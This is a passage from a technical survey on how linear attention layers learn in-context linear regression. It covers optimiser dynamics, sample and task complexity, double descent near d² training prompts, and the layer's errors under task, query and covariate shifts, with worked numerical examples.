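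For multi-head linear attention on the same regression task, their theory predicts that gradient flow learns one head after another and spectral gradient flow learns all heads at once. They illustrate both with a two-dimensional simulation. To see how large the difference can be in the reduced equation, suppose that each head is already on its own eigenvector and that its value, key and query all grow at speed one. Component $j$ is then complete when each factor reaches $\gamma_j^{-1/3}$. With variances 4 and 1 and ten examples, the two components are complete at times 0.59 and 0.85. Under gradient flow from a starting size of 0.1, the second component took 17 times as long as the first to reach half its final value.

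The merged layer and the two-layer linear network train identically under methods such as gradient descent and Adam, which update each weight from its own gradients. Zhang, Singh and colleagues state that this holds for any optimiser, but it fails for Muon. In the attention layer $U_i$ is a $d\times d$ matrix, while in the network it is a single row of an $H\times d^2$ matrix, and the two shapes have different singular values.

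The optimal predictor for this regression task is unique, so a spectral optimiser that reaches the minimum of the population loss learns the same preconditioned step. The choice of optimiser can matter more when many solutions fit the training data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input domains and seven output domains, connected by a shared layer, on only two of the seven possible outputs for each input. Stochastic gradient descent and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent gave the right outputs for the unseen pairs too, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, the dimension of the underlying task. The network trained with spectral gradient descent memorised the training pairs and did poorly on the others.

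## Training on finitely many tasks with stochastic gradient descent

With a limited number $T$ of prompts, training cannot use the population loss and instead lowers the average error on those prompts,

$$\hat L=\frac1{2T}\sum_{t=1}^T(\hat y_t-y_t)^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the query's label in prompt $t$. The number $k$ of different task vectors among the prompts can be limited too. With too few prompts, the data do not pin down the $d^2$ entries of the preconditioner. With too few tasks, training learns the covariance of those particular tasks instead of the true one. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, bound the error of stochastic gradient descent when every prompt has a new task. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculate the error for given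 numbers of prompts and tasks when the dimension is large.

### One matrix and one pass through the data

Wu and colleagues fix $p$ and $r$ at zero and replace the product $uU^\top$ with a single trainable matrix $A$, which makes the squared loss convex, as in the earlier one-matrix models. The population optimum is still $\Gamma^{-1}$, but label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ changes the trace term of $\Gamma$ to $(\operatorname{tr}\Lambda+\sigma^2)/N$. The theorem is therefore about how much data the layer needs, not the difficulty of training two factors, which they leave to future work.

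Stochastic gradient descent uses each prompt once. After computing $g_t$ from the examples of prompt $t$, it makes the update

$$A_t=A_{t-1}-\eta_t\big(x_t^\top A_{t-1}g_t-y_t\big)\,x_tg_t^\top ,$$

where $x_t$ is the query. The step size $\eta_t$ starts at $\eta_0$, stays constant for about $T/\log T$ steps, and is then halved again and again at the same interval. Large early steps cover the distance to the minimum, and small late steps average out the randomness of individual prompts.

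Averaged over prompts, the update moves $A$ by $-\eta_t\Lambda(A-\Gamma^{-1})\Gamma\Lambda$. In the eigenvector basis of $\Lambda$, each entry $A_{ij}$ approaches its target at its own rate $h_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j\gamma_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_j$ are eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ and $\Gamma$. For a start at $A_0=0$ and task vectors from $N(0,I)$, the bound on the expected excess error is, up to a constant factor,

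$$\sum_i\frac{h_{ii}}{\gamma_i^2}\prod_{t=1}^T(1-\eta_th_{ii})^2\;+\;(\operatorname{tr}\Lambda+\sigma^2)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{T_{\text{eff}}},$$

$$T_{\text{eff}}=\frac{T}{\log T},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i,j}\min\{1,(T_{\text{eff}}\,\eta_0h_{ij})^2\}.$$

The sum on the left is the error that would remain if the same steps followed the exact gradient of the population loss, and it shrinks exponentially. The other term is the error caused by random prompts. Its numerator, the effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$, is roughly the number of entries of $A$ learned so far. Entries with a very small $h_{ij}$ have barely changed, so they have accumulated little noise. A larger $\eta_0$ shrinks the exponential term but raises $D_{\text{eff}}$. The theorem also requires $\eta_0\le1/(c\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma\Lambda))$ for a constant $c>1$, which keeps the random updates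 stable.

In the running example, with variances 4 and 1 and ten noiseless examples, the four rates are 78.4, 19.6, 6.4 and 1.6. If we ignore the constant $c$, the largest allowed step is $1/106$. With this step, the fastest entry counts in full toward $D_{\text{eff}}$ almost immediately, but the slowest does so only when $T_{\text{eff}}$ reaches 66, which takes about 400 prompts. After that, $D_{\text{eff}}=4$ and the random error falls as $1/T_{\text{eff}}$.

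The hard part of the proof is tracking this random error. The covariance of the error in $A$ has $d^4$ entries, and the map that updates it is a tensor of order eight. Wu and colleagues show that the loss depends only on how this covariance acts on diagonal matrices, so only $d^2$ numbers need to be tracked.

### How many tasks is that?

Wu and colleagues describe the required number of tasks as independent of the dimension, which holds if the input variances fall off quickly. If the total variance and noise variance are both 1 and the $i$th input variance is proportional to $2^{-i}$, their bound is of order $(N^2+\log^2T_{\text{eff}})/T_{\text{eff}}$, which does not depend on the dimension $d$. If the $i$th variance is instead proportional to $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, the bound falls roughly as $T_{\text{eff}}^{-(1-1/a)}$ once $T_{\text{eff}}$ is large enough.

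With $d$ equal variances and prompts of at most $d$ examples, the picture is much less favourable. The bound is then

$$\frac Nd+\frac{T_{\text{eff}}}{d^2}\quad\text{for }T_{\text{eff}}\le d^2,\qquad\qquad \frac{d^2}{T_{\text{eff}}}\quad\text{for }T_{\text{eff}}>d^2 .$$

An untrained layer that always predicts zero has an excess error of order $N/d$, so the bound guarantees an improvement only when $T_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds about $d^3/N$. For 100 dimensions and ten examples, that is 100,000. When $T_{\text{eff}}$ is below $d^2$, the bound gets worse with more data.

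The main experiment had $d=100$, $N=200$, noise variance 1 and variances $2^{-1},\dots,2^{-100}$. As the number of tasks rose from 10 to 100,000, the error fell towards that of ridge regression, and changing the dimension between 10 and 100 made little difference. These results support the general trend but not the stated rate, which requires $T_{\text{eff}}$ to be far larger than $N^3$ (8 million in this experiment).

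### The comparison with ridge regression

Wu and colleagues prove that once training has reached $\Gamma^{-1}$, the layer's error on prompts of the training length is within a constant factor of that of optimally tuned ridge regression, provided the noise is at least comparable to the signal. They call the layer Bayes optimal on this basis. This is the same kind of guarantee as the one described earlier for the linear transformer block.

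In high dimension with equal variances, that factor can be calculated. Scale the inputs so that the signal in a label has variance 1. Lu and colleagues derive the error of ridge regression in this setting, and their formula is equivalent to

$$e=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{N/d}{\sigma^2+e}} .$$

The layer's error is given by the same expression with the $e$ on the right-hand side replaced by 1, because with a fixed matrix the whole signal acts as noise. With $N=2d$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the error is 0.41 for ridge regression and 0.50 for the layer. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, which is far below the signal, it is 0.01 for ridge regression and 0.34 for the layer.

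The prompt length matters as well. If test prompts have $M$ examples instead of $N$, the layer's error gains the extra term

$$(\mu_M-\mu_N)^2\sum_i\min\Big\{\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_N^2},\frac1{\lambda_i}\Big\}\min\Big\{\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_M},1\Big\},\qquad \mu_M\approx\frac{\sigma^2}M,\quad \mu_N\approx\frac{\sigma^2}N .$$

Ridge regression adjusts its penalty to each prompt, while the layer's matrix is fixed for length $N$, so the layer's steps are too large on shorter prompts. For variances proportional to $i^{-a}$, the layer's error on a shorter prompt of length $M$ is larger than that of ridge regression by a factor of order $(N/M)^{1/a}$. In a simulation with 20 dimensions and $N=40$, the two errors were close for $M$ near 40 and differed more when $M$ was much smaller.

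Wu and colleagues also changed how the labels were generated. Uniform noise of the same variance made little difference, as expected, because the loss of a layer with $p=r=0$ depends on the noise only through its variance. The error rose considerably when the label was a sigmoid of $w^\top x$, and rose the most when it was the square of $w^\top x$, which has no linear part.

### The peak at $d^2$ prompts

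Lu and colleagues take a fixed set of prompts and choose the weights that minimise the squared error plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. They do not analyse stochastic gradient descent. They train $A$ and the block $r$, with $p$ fixed at zero. The problem is ordinary ridge regression with about $d^2$ unknowns, since $A$ has $d^2$ entries and $r$ adds only $d$.

Inputs come from $N(0,I/d)$, and each prompt's task vector is one of $k$ vectors drawn once from $N(0,I)$. Lu and colleagues let $d$ grow while three ratios stay fixed:

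- $N/d$, because estimating a $d$-dimensional coefficient vector takes about $d$ examples;
- $k/d$, because estimating the covariance of the tasks takes about $d$ tasks;
- $\tau=T/d^2$, because $A$ has $d^2$ entries.

In this limit the errors on new tasks and on training tasks converge to explicit functions of the ratios and the noise. The paper describes part of its derivation as non-rigorous, but simulations with $d=100$ lie on the predicted curves.

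The formula becomes simple if every prompt has a new task and the penalty tends to zero. Let $e_\star=\frac{(1+\sigma^2)d}{N+(1+\sigma^2)d}$ be the error of the layer with $A=\Gamma^{-1}$. The expected squared error, now including the noise in the query's label, is

$$\mathcal E=\begin{cases}(1-e_\star)(1-\tau)+\dfrac{e_\star+\sigma^2}{1-\tau}, & \tau<1,\\[2mm] (e_\star+\sigma^2)\,\dfrac{\tau}{\tau-1}, & \tau>1.\end{cases}$$

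The table evaluates it for noise variance 0.01.

| Prompts, $T/d^2$ | Error, very long prompts | Error, $N=10d$ | Error, $N=d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 5.17 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.12 | 5.64 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| unlimited | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

With very long prompts and $d=100$, the error shows double descent as the number of training prompts increases. An untrained layer predicts zero and has an error of 1.01. The error falls to 0.20 with 9,000 training prompts, its lowest value before the peak, then returns to 1.01 with 9,900 and grows without bound as the number approaches 10,000. Beyond 10,000 it falls again, to 0.11 with 11,000 prompts and 0.02 with 20,000.

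With fewer than $d^2$ training prompts, the layer can fit every label exactly, including the noise. Near $d^2$ prompts, only one exact fit exists, and it usually needs very large weights. Additional prompts make an exact fit impossible, so the noise starts to average out. Noise here means everything that even the best layer cannot predict, $e_\star+\sigma^2$. When $N=d$, this noise is so large that there is no initial descent, and training the layer on fewer than $d^2$ prompts only makes its predictions worse.

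Beyond the peak, the layer has lower error than a constant prediction of zero when $\tau>(1+\sigma^2)\big(1+(1+\sigma^2)d/N\big)$. For short prompts, this requires about $(1+\sigma^2)^2d^3/N$ prompts. That number scales with $d$ and $N$ in the same way as in Wu and colleagues' bound for one-pass training with equal variances, although the two training procedures are quite different. The one-pass bound has no infinite peak, and a larger penalty also flattens the peak. Lu and colleagues doubt that double descent would occur when each update uses fresh data.

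They trained larger models with Adam on fixed data sets, with $d$ equal to 20, 40 or 80 and $N=d$. In linear attention with separate query, key and value matrices, the error rose with the number of prompts until it peaked at close to $d^2$ prompts, which matches the prediction in the last column. The threshold also grew roughly as a power of $d$ in softmax models, with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13.

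### From the training tasks to new ones

Now let prompts be plentiful and tasks few. The best $A$ for the training distribution follows from the general formula for correlated coefficients. The task covariance is replaced by the sample version $F=\frac1k\sum_jw_jw_j^\top$, and in high dimension the result is

$$A=d\,F(F+qI)^{-1},\qquad q=\frac{(1+\sigma^2)\,d}N .$$

This equals $\Gamma^{-1}$, which here is $\frac d{1+q}I$, only if $F$ is the identity. Lu and colleagues' formula for unlimited prompts is exactly the error of this matrix. The next table lists this error for $N=10d$ and noise variance 0.01.

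| Distinct tasks, $k/d$ | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With $k < d$ tasks, $F$ has no component in some directions, and the layer takes no step along them. New tasks have components in those directions, so the layer loses at least a fraction $1-k/d$ of their signal. With $k > d$ tasks, $F$ covers every direction, and the only remaining effect is an uneven shrinkage that disappears as $k$ grows.

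Lu and colleagues measure the transition by the difference between the two errors. As prompts become very long and very numerous, with the ratio of $\tau$ to $N/d$ held constant, this difference tends to zero for $k>d$, while for $k<d$ it is

$$\Big(1-\frac kd\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{N/d}{\tau}\Big).$$

The paper prints the last fraction upside down. The version above follows from the paper's error formula, and only this version agrees with its result that, for $k\le d$ and a fixed $\tau>1$, the error on new tasks grows without limit as prompts get longer.

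This growth is surprising, since longer prompts contain more information. In directions that no training task covers, the vector $g$ contains only sampling noise, which shrinks as $N$ grows. Training without a penalty uses this tiny noise to fit leftover errors, which produces large, meaningless entries in $A$. A new task has real signal in those directions, which the layer multiplies by these entries. With $k=d/2$, $T=2d^2$ and noise variance 0.01, the error on new tasks is 1.23 for $N=d$, 0.89 for $N=10d$ and 1.27 for $N=100d$. A penalty on the weights prevents the divergence.

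The linear layer can store only the second moments of the training tasks, which is much less than a list of tasks, although the phase with few tasks is usually called "memorisation". A predictor that memorised every task $w_j$ would average them, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. Lu and colleagues show that this predictor improves extremely slowly on new tasks, because it needs a number of training tasks exponential in $d$ to have one near every new task. For the linear layer, about $d$ tasks determine the second moments reasonably well, and the difference between its two errors falls as $d/k$. Raventós and colleagues had seen a similar transition in full transformers in 2023. In a two-block softmax model that Lu and colleagues trained, the difference vanished at somewhat fewer than $d$ tasks.

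### Tasks that span part of the space

The training tasks can also be unlimited in number but confined to some directions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* draws each task vector from one of several Gaussians, each concentrated on its own low-dimensional subspace, with inputs from $N(0,I)$. Its theorems about new tasks concern the best weights for this distribution, not the weights a particular training run produces.

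The best preconditioner depends on the tasks only through their overall covariance, and not on the shape of the distribution. As prompts get longer, it tends to the projection $P$ onto the span of all the subspaces together, whereas $\Gamma^{-1}$ tends to the identity. Two results of the paper follow. A test task that combines directions from different subspaces may have had zero probability in training, but it lies in the span, so with long prompts only the label noise $\sigma^2$ remains. If the test subspace is instead tilted out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the error is

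$$m\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2,$$

where $m$ is the dimension of the span. The projection removes the part of the task vector that sticks out, and that part has mean squared length $m\sin^2\theta$. In the paper's experiments, GPT-2 models behaved in much the same way.

The paper calls the failure outside the span a fundamental limitation of in-context learning. For the linear layer, it depends on the order in which the theorem takes its limits. The tasks have a small variance $\epsilon$ in every direction, and the theorem sends $\epsilon$ to zero before it lets the prompts grow. For fixed $\epsilon$, the multiplier outside the span is

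$$\Big[1+\frac1N+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_w+\sigma^2}{N\epsilon}\Big]^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the task covariance. This tends to 1 as $N$ grows. For two five-dimensional subspaces in 20 dimensions, no noise and $\epsilon=0.01$, it reaches about one half at 500 examples. So a small amount of variation in the missing directions is enough if the training prompts are long.

The same paper studies training speed with the value, key and query matrices all trainable, using gradient flow and infinitely long prompts. When two task subspaces overlap, the shared directions have twice the variance of the others. The layer learns the shared directions first and the others soon after, as a single head with several key-query pairs does. The long initial plateau is up to 17% shorter than with a single Gaussian that spreads the same total variance evenly over the span. This calculation assumes a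 power law between the two groups of weights, an assumption the paper checks by simulation. Only the task covariance enters the equations, so the gain comes from the unequal variances, and a single Gaussian with the same covariance would train equally fast.

### Descriptions from statistical physics

Li, Bai and Huang (2025), in *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, train the merged key-query matrix with the value matrix fixed at the identity. In the notation used here, $u=1$, $p=0$, and $U$ and $r$ are trainable. Each prompt has its own task. The training loss is again quadratic and has the form of the energy of a spin glass, a model of a magnet with random couplings between its atoms. The weights correspond to the spins, and the training prompts determine the couplings.

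This permits the use of approximation methods from physics. With ten dimensions and 100 examples per prompt, an iterative method called approximate message passing found the same weights as stochastic gradient descent. With 1,000 training prompts, $U$ was close to a multiple of the identity and $r$ was close to zero, as $\Gamma^{-1}$ requires for these inputs. The weights did not have this structure when there were only ten training prompts.

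The obstacle with few prompts is that many weights fit the data equally well, and most of them predict badly on new tasks. Li, Bai and Huang instead attribute the failure with ten prompts to many local minima that trap training. The training loss is quadratic, so it cannot have separate local minima. Without a penalty, its minima form one connected flat set, and any positive penalty leaves exactly one minimum. The separate valleys in their plot probably come from reducing 1,000 random points in a 121-dimensional space to two dimensions and interpolating between them.

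*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, which trains the same weights, solves gradient flow exactly on a finite set of prompts. The training loss has a constant Hessian, so the weights converge exponentially to the ridge regression solution along each eigenvector of the Hessian, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. With ten dimensions and ten prompts, the training error fell almost to zero while the test error rose. With 100 prompts, the test error fell steadily.

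The eigenvalues also show how the peak at $d^2$ prompts builds up during training. With $r=0$ and fewer than $d^2$ prompts, $d^2-T$ eigenvalues are zero, so the data never move the weights in those directions. For more than $d^2$ prompts, the paper finds that the eigenvalues approximately fill the range

$$h\Big(1-\frac1{\sqrt\tau}\Big)^2\quad\text{to}\quad h\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt\tau}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\frac1{d^3}\Big(1+\frac{d+1}N\Big),$$

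where $h$ is the common value they would have with unlimited prompts. With $2d^2$ prompts, the slowest direction takes about 12 times as long to converge as it would with unlimited data, and with $1.1d^2$ prompts about 460 times. The largest errors from fitted noise build up in these slow directions, so training that stops early avoids much of the peak.

The result is close to $\Gamma^{-1}$ only with many more than $d^2$ prompts and a weak penalty. With unlimited prompts, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the preconditioner by $h/(h+\lambda)$, so $\lambda$ must be well below $1/d^3$. Both papers evaluate the trained matrix by its cosine similarity to the identity, which is unaffected by this rescaling. They also call the number of prompts "task diversity", since each prompt has a new task. The transition they observe therefore mostly reflects having enough prompts to determine $d^2$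 weights, and differs from the transition at $d$ distinct tasks.

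## Predictions on new prompts and under changed input covariance

Once training has converged, the layer's prediction for any prompt of $M$ examples is

$$\hat y = x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_ix_i .$$

In this formula, the training length $N$ appears only through $\Gamma$, and the test examples appear only through the average. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to calculate the layer's error on tasks outside the training distribution and to determine which changes in the data leave its predictions accurate. The layer still predicts well with new coefficient vectors and new queries. But a change in the input covariance, which wouldn't harm least squares, can make the layer worse than always predicting zero.

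### The error on a new task

Suppose the pairs $(x,y)$ in a test prompt are independent draws from one joint distribution. The inputs are $N(0,\Lambda)$, as in training, but $y$ can depend on $x$ in any way. The best linear predictor of $y$ has the coefficient vector $a=\Lambda^{-1}\mathbb E[yx]$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the vector $yx$. Theorem 4.2 of Zhang and colleagues, with its last term written as a single product, gives the layer's expected squared error as

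$$\mathbb E\big[(a^\top x_q-y_q)^2\big]+\frac1M\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma\,\Gamma^{-2}\Lambda\big)+\frac1{N^2}\,a^\top\Gamma^{-2}\Lambda\,\big(\Lambda+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)I\big)^2a .$$

The first term is the error of the best linear predictor. To derive the others, let $b=\Gamma^{-1}\Lambda a$, the coefficient vector that the layer would use if the average of $y_ix_i$ equalled its expectation. Since $\Gamma-\Lambda=\frac1N(\Lambda+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)I)$, the difference $a-b$ is of order $1/N$, and squaring it gives the last term. The average of $M$ independent vectors has covariance $\Sigma/M$, which gives the middle term. The cross terms vanish because the average's deviation from its expectation has mean zero given the query, and the residual of the best linear predictor is uncorrelated with every linear function of $x_q$. The proof uses only the covariance of the inputs,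 so the formula also holds for non-Gaussian inputs with the same covariance and finite moments.

For noiseless linear labels the first term is zero and $\Sigma=(w^\top\Lambda w)\Lambda+\Lambda ww^\top\Lambda$. Averaging over $w$ from $N(0,I)$, Zhang and colleagues bound the error by

$$\Big[\frac{d+1}{M}+\frac{1+2d+\kappa d^2}{N^2}\Big]\operatorname{tr}\Lambda ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ to the smallest. The exact formula is easy to evaluate for the running example with input variances 4 and 1, where always predicting zero has an error of 5.

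| Training length $N$ | $M=10$ | $M=100$ | $M=1000$ | Unlimited $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 0.145 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 1000 | 1.49 | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.00006 |

Long test prompts cannot make up for short training prompts. As $M$ grows, the average of $y_ix_i$ approaches $\Lambda w$, so the layer's coefficient vector approaches $\Gamma^{-1}\Lambda w$. After training on prompts of ten examples, the first coefficient in this limit is 0.82 times its true value and the second is 0.63 times. With a thousand test examples, the sampling noise that made this shrinkage useful is almost gone, but the trained weights still shrink the coefficients, so the error does not fall to zero. Ridge regression avoids this because its fixed penalty has less effect as examples accumulate.

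Training on longer prompts can also increase the error on short ones. A layer trained on prompts of 1,000 examples takes nearly full-length steps, and its error on ten-example prompts is 1.49, compared with 1.11 for the layer trained on ten-example prompts. For each finite test length in the table, the error is lowest when the training prompts are the same length as the test prompts.

The error left at unlimited $M$ shrinks as $1/N^2$ only once $N$ is well above $d$. For $\Lambda=I$, this error is $\big(\frac{d+1}{N+d+1}\big)^2$ times the error of predicting zero. With 100 dimensions and training prompts of 100 examples, that factor is about a quarter.

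A layer that is competitive with the best linear predictor can still have a large error when that predictor is poor. For example, if there are ten independent inputs of variance 1 and the label is the square of the first input, the best linear predictor is zero, with an error of 3. A layer trained and tested on prompts of ten examples has an error of about 3.95, because it still takes a step along an average that contains only sampling noise.

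### New tasks and new queries

Zhang and colleagues sort the changes between training and testing into three kinds, which Garg and colleagues had earlier tested on full transformers. A task shift changes how the labels depend on the inputs. A query shift gives the query a different distribution from the examples. A covariate shift changes the input distribution between training and testing.

Theorem 4.2 covers task shifts because it holds for any coefficient vector $w$, even one unlikely under $N(0,I)$. The prediction is also exactly linear in the labels, so multiplying every coefficient by ten multiplies the prediction by ten and leaves the relative error unchanged.

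The direction of $w$ matters more than its length, especially if the training tasks favoured some directions. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) calculate the error when the training tasks have covariance $C_{\text{train}}$ and the test tasks have covariance $C_{\text{test}}$. Their inputs are isotropic throughout, so only the task distribution changes. They use the high-dimensional limit of Lu and colleagues, with limited numbers of prompts and distinct tasks.

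With unlimited prompts and tasks, the effect follows from the preconditioner for correlated coefficients. Let $t$ be the variance of the training tasks in some eigendirection of $C_{\text{train}}$, let $\bar t$ be the average of these variances, and let $q=(\bar t+\sigma^2)\,d/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the label noise. The layer recovers a fraction $t/(t+q)$ of the coefficient in that direction, which leaves a share

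$$\Big(\frac{q}{t+q}\Big)^2$$

of the test signal as error. With $\bar t=1$, $N=2d$ and noise variance 0.01, the share is 4% in a direction with $t=2$ and 70% in one with $t=0.1$. Letey and colleagues' full formula has the same structure. The test error is a part that depends on $C_{\text{test}}$ only through its total variance, plus the inner product of $C_{\text{test}}$ with a matrix that is largest where $C_{\text{train}}$ is smallest.

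For a fixed total variance, therefore, the easiest test tasks lie entirely along the strongest training direction, and they are easier than the training tasks themselves. Adding distinct training tasks lowers the error on well-aligned test tasks, but Letey and colleagues find that it can raise the error on poorly aligned ones.

They also show that training on the test distribution is not always best. When the variances of the test tasks decay as a power law and there are few distinct training tasks, training on tasks with a somewhat steeper decay gives a lower test error, because the layer then learns a few important directions well. The advantage disappears with unlimited prompts and tasks, since training then finds the best preconditioner for the training distribution, so no other distribution can give a lower test error than the test distribution itself.

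To test their alignment measure on a more complex network, Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs on 20-dimensional tasks. The measure's rank correlation with the network's test error was 0.99. A much simpler measure, the trace of $C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1}$, reached 0.96, so the experiment is stronger evidence that alignment matters than that the exact formula is right.

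Changing the query distribution also has a mild effect if the query is independent of the examples. The layer forms the same coefficient vector for every query, so the query distribution affects only the weight given to each coefficient's error. In the running example with ten in-context examples, giving the query variances 1 and 4 instead of 4 and 1 raises the error from 1.11 to 1.68, because the less accurate coefficient now gets more weight. Retraining with such queries would not help, since the best preconditioner doesn't depend on the query distribution.

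The layer can predict badly if the query depends on the examples. Zhang and colleagues say the prediction is zero when the query is orthogonal to all the example inputs, as Garg and colleagues observed. For the linear layer, this is exact only if $\Gamma$ is a multiple of the identity. A single example at $(1,1)$ and a query at $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal, but with variances 4 and 1, $x_q^\top\Gamma^{-1}x_1$ is about $-0.42$. When $w$ is drawn from $N(0,I)$, a noiseless example gives no information about $w$ in an orthogonal direction, so the best guess is zero and the layer's nonzero prediction only adds error.

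### Changing the covariance of the inputs

Multiply every example input by a constant $c$ and let the labels follow, so that $y_i=w^\top(cx_i)$. Each product $y_ix_i$ grows by a factor of $c^2$. The preconditioner stays the same, so the prediction for a given query is exactly $c^2$ times what it was. If both prompt lengths are large, this means

$$\hat y\approx c^2\,w^\top x_q .$$

Multiplying the prompt's example inputs by $c$, with the query $x_q$ and the weights $w$ fixed, multiplies the trained transformer's prediction by $c^2$, but the correct answer is still $w^\top x_q$. Doubling the inputs therefore quadruples the prediction and makes the squared error nine times that of always predicting zero. If the query is multiplied by $c$ too, the prediction and the correct answer both gain another factor of $c$, so their ratio is unchanged. Least squares divides by the prompt's own sample covariance,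 which also grows by $c^2$, so its coefficients do not change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a trained transformer can resemble least squares on familiar data while running a different algorithm.

The total variance doesn't have to change for this to happen. For test inputs with covariance $\Lambda_t$, the noiseless error of a layer with preconditioner $A$ is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big[\Lambda_t(A\Lambda_t-I)(A\Lambda_t-I)^\top\big]+\frac1M\operatorname{tr}\big[\Lambda_tA\big(\Lambda_t^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda_t)\Lambda_t\big)A^\top\big].$$

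A lemma in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same expression, plus noise terms, when $A$ is a multiple of the identity. If the layer is trained on variances 4 and 1 with ten examples per prompt, and the two variances are swapped at test time, it applies the larger step meant for the low-variance coordinate to the high-variance one. Its estimate of that coefficient is then 2.5 times the true value. The error is 15.3 with ten examples in the test prompt and 9.6 with unlimited examples, compared with 5 for always predicting zero.

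### Training on many covariances

Zhang and colleagues test whether the layer learns to adjust to the covariance when it varies during training. They give each training prompt its own diagonal covariance matrix, and the query has the same covariance as the examples. The variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are independent random numbers, strictly positive and with finite third moments.

Their Theorem 4.5 shows that training still works as optimisation. Gradient flow starts from the same balanced family as before, now with

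$$\sigma^2<\frac{2\,\|\mathbb E[\Lambda]\,\Theta\|_F^2}{\sqrt d\;\mathbb E\big[\|\Gamma\|_{op}\|\Lambda\|_F^2\big]},$$

where $\sigma$ is again the scale of the initial weights and both $\Lambda$ and $\Gamma$ vary between prompts. It converges to the compromise given earlier, a diagonal $A$ with entries $\mathbb E[\lambda_i^2]/\mathbb E[\gamma_i\lambda_i^2]$. By the sign-flip argument, this is a global minimum of the population loss over all the weights.

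Even at the minimum of the loss, the layer can predict incorrectly. On a long test prompt with covariance $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$, it predicts $x_q^\top A\Lambda_{\text{new}}w$, which is correct for every $w$ and $x_q$ only if $A=\Lambda_{\text{new}}^{-1}$. Because $A$ is fixed after training, this equality can hold for at most one covariance.

For long training prompts $\gamma_i$ tends to $\lambda_i$, so each entry of $A$ tends to $\mathbb E[\lambda^2]/\mathbb E[\lambda^3]$. Zhang and colleagues take variances from the exponential distribution with mean 1, whose first three moments are 1, 2 and 6. Then $A=\frac26I=\frac13I$, and averaging the prediction over new covariances gives

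$$\mathbb E[\hat y]\;\to\;\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb E[\lambda^3]}\,\mathbb E[\lambda]\;w^\top x_q=\frac13\,w^\top x_q .$$

So even after training on exactly this mixture of covariances, the average prediction is a third of the true value.

The multiplier is this small because prompts with large variance dominate the average squared error. In a direction with variance $\lambda$, a multiplier $a$ recovers a fraction $a\lambda$ of the coefficient, and the error is $\lambda(1-a\lambda)^2$. Choosing $a=1$ would make the average prediction correct, but it would overshoot so badly in the high-variance directions that its error would be three times that of predicting zero. With $a=\frac13$, the layer is exact at $\lambda=3$ and undershoots for smaller $\lambda$, which make up 95% of the variances.

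The one-third average holds the query fixed while the covariance varies. In the training distribution, however, a large query coordinate is evidence of a large variance. Given a query coordinate of size $|x|$, the mean of $\lambda$ is $\frac12+|x|/\sqrt2$, so the average multiplier ranges from one sixth for a tiny $|x|$ to above one for a very large one. The failure remains, but the amount of shrinkage depends on the query.

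A cleaner measure is the layer's error as a fraction of the error of predicting zero. For long prompts and identically distributed variances, the best possible value is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]^2}{\mathbb E[\lambda]\,\mathbb E[\lambda^3]} .$$

This is zero only if $\lambda$ never varies, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It is one third for exponential variances, and still 11% for the much milder variation where $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Short training prompts shrink the step further. With exponential variances, the exact entry of $A$ is $1/\big(3+\frac{d+5}N\big)$, which is 0.28 for 20 dimensions and 40 examples.

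### Full transformers under the same shifts

Zhang and colleagues ran the same test in 2023 on GPT-2 networks with 12 layers and 8 heads. They trained the networks for 500,000 steps on noiseless tasks in 20 dimensions, with prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. They trained some networks only on inputs with identity covariance and others on inputs with exponential variances. The test prompts had either identity covariance or exponential variances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, which made the inputs 1, 2 or 3 times as large.

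The next table gives the linear layer's error in the limit of long prompts, as a multiple of the error from predicting zero. Least squares would have zero error in every row.

| Test inputs | Layer trained on identity covariance | Layer trained on exponential variances |
|---|---|---|
| Identity covariance | 0 | 0.44 |
| Exponential variances, scale 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Exponential variances, scale 4 | 81 | 6.3 |
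| Exponential variances, scale 9 | 451 | 43 |

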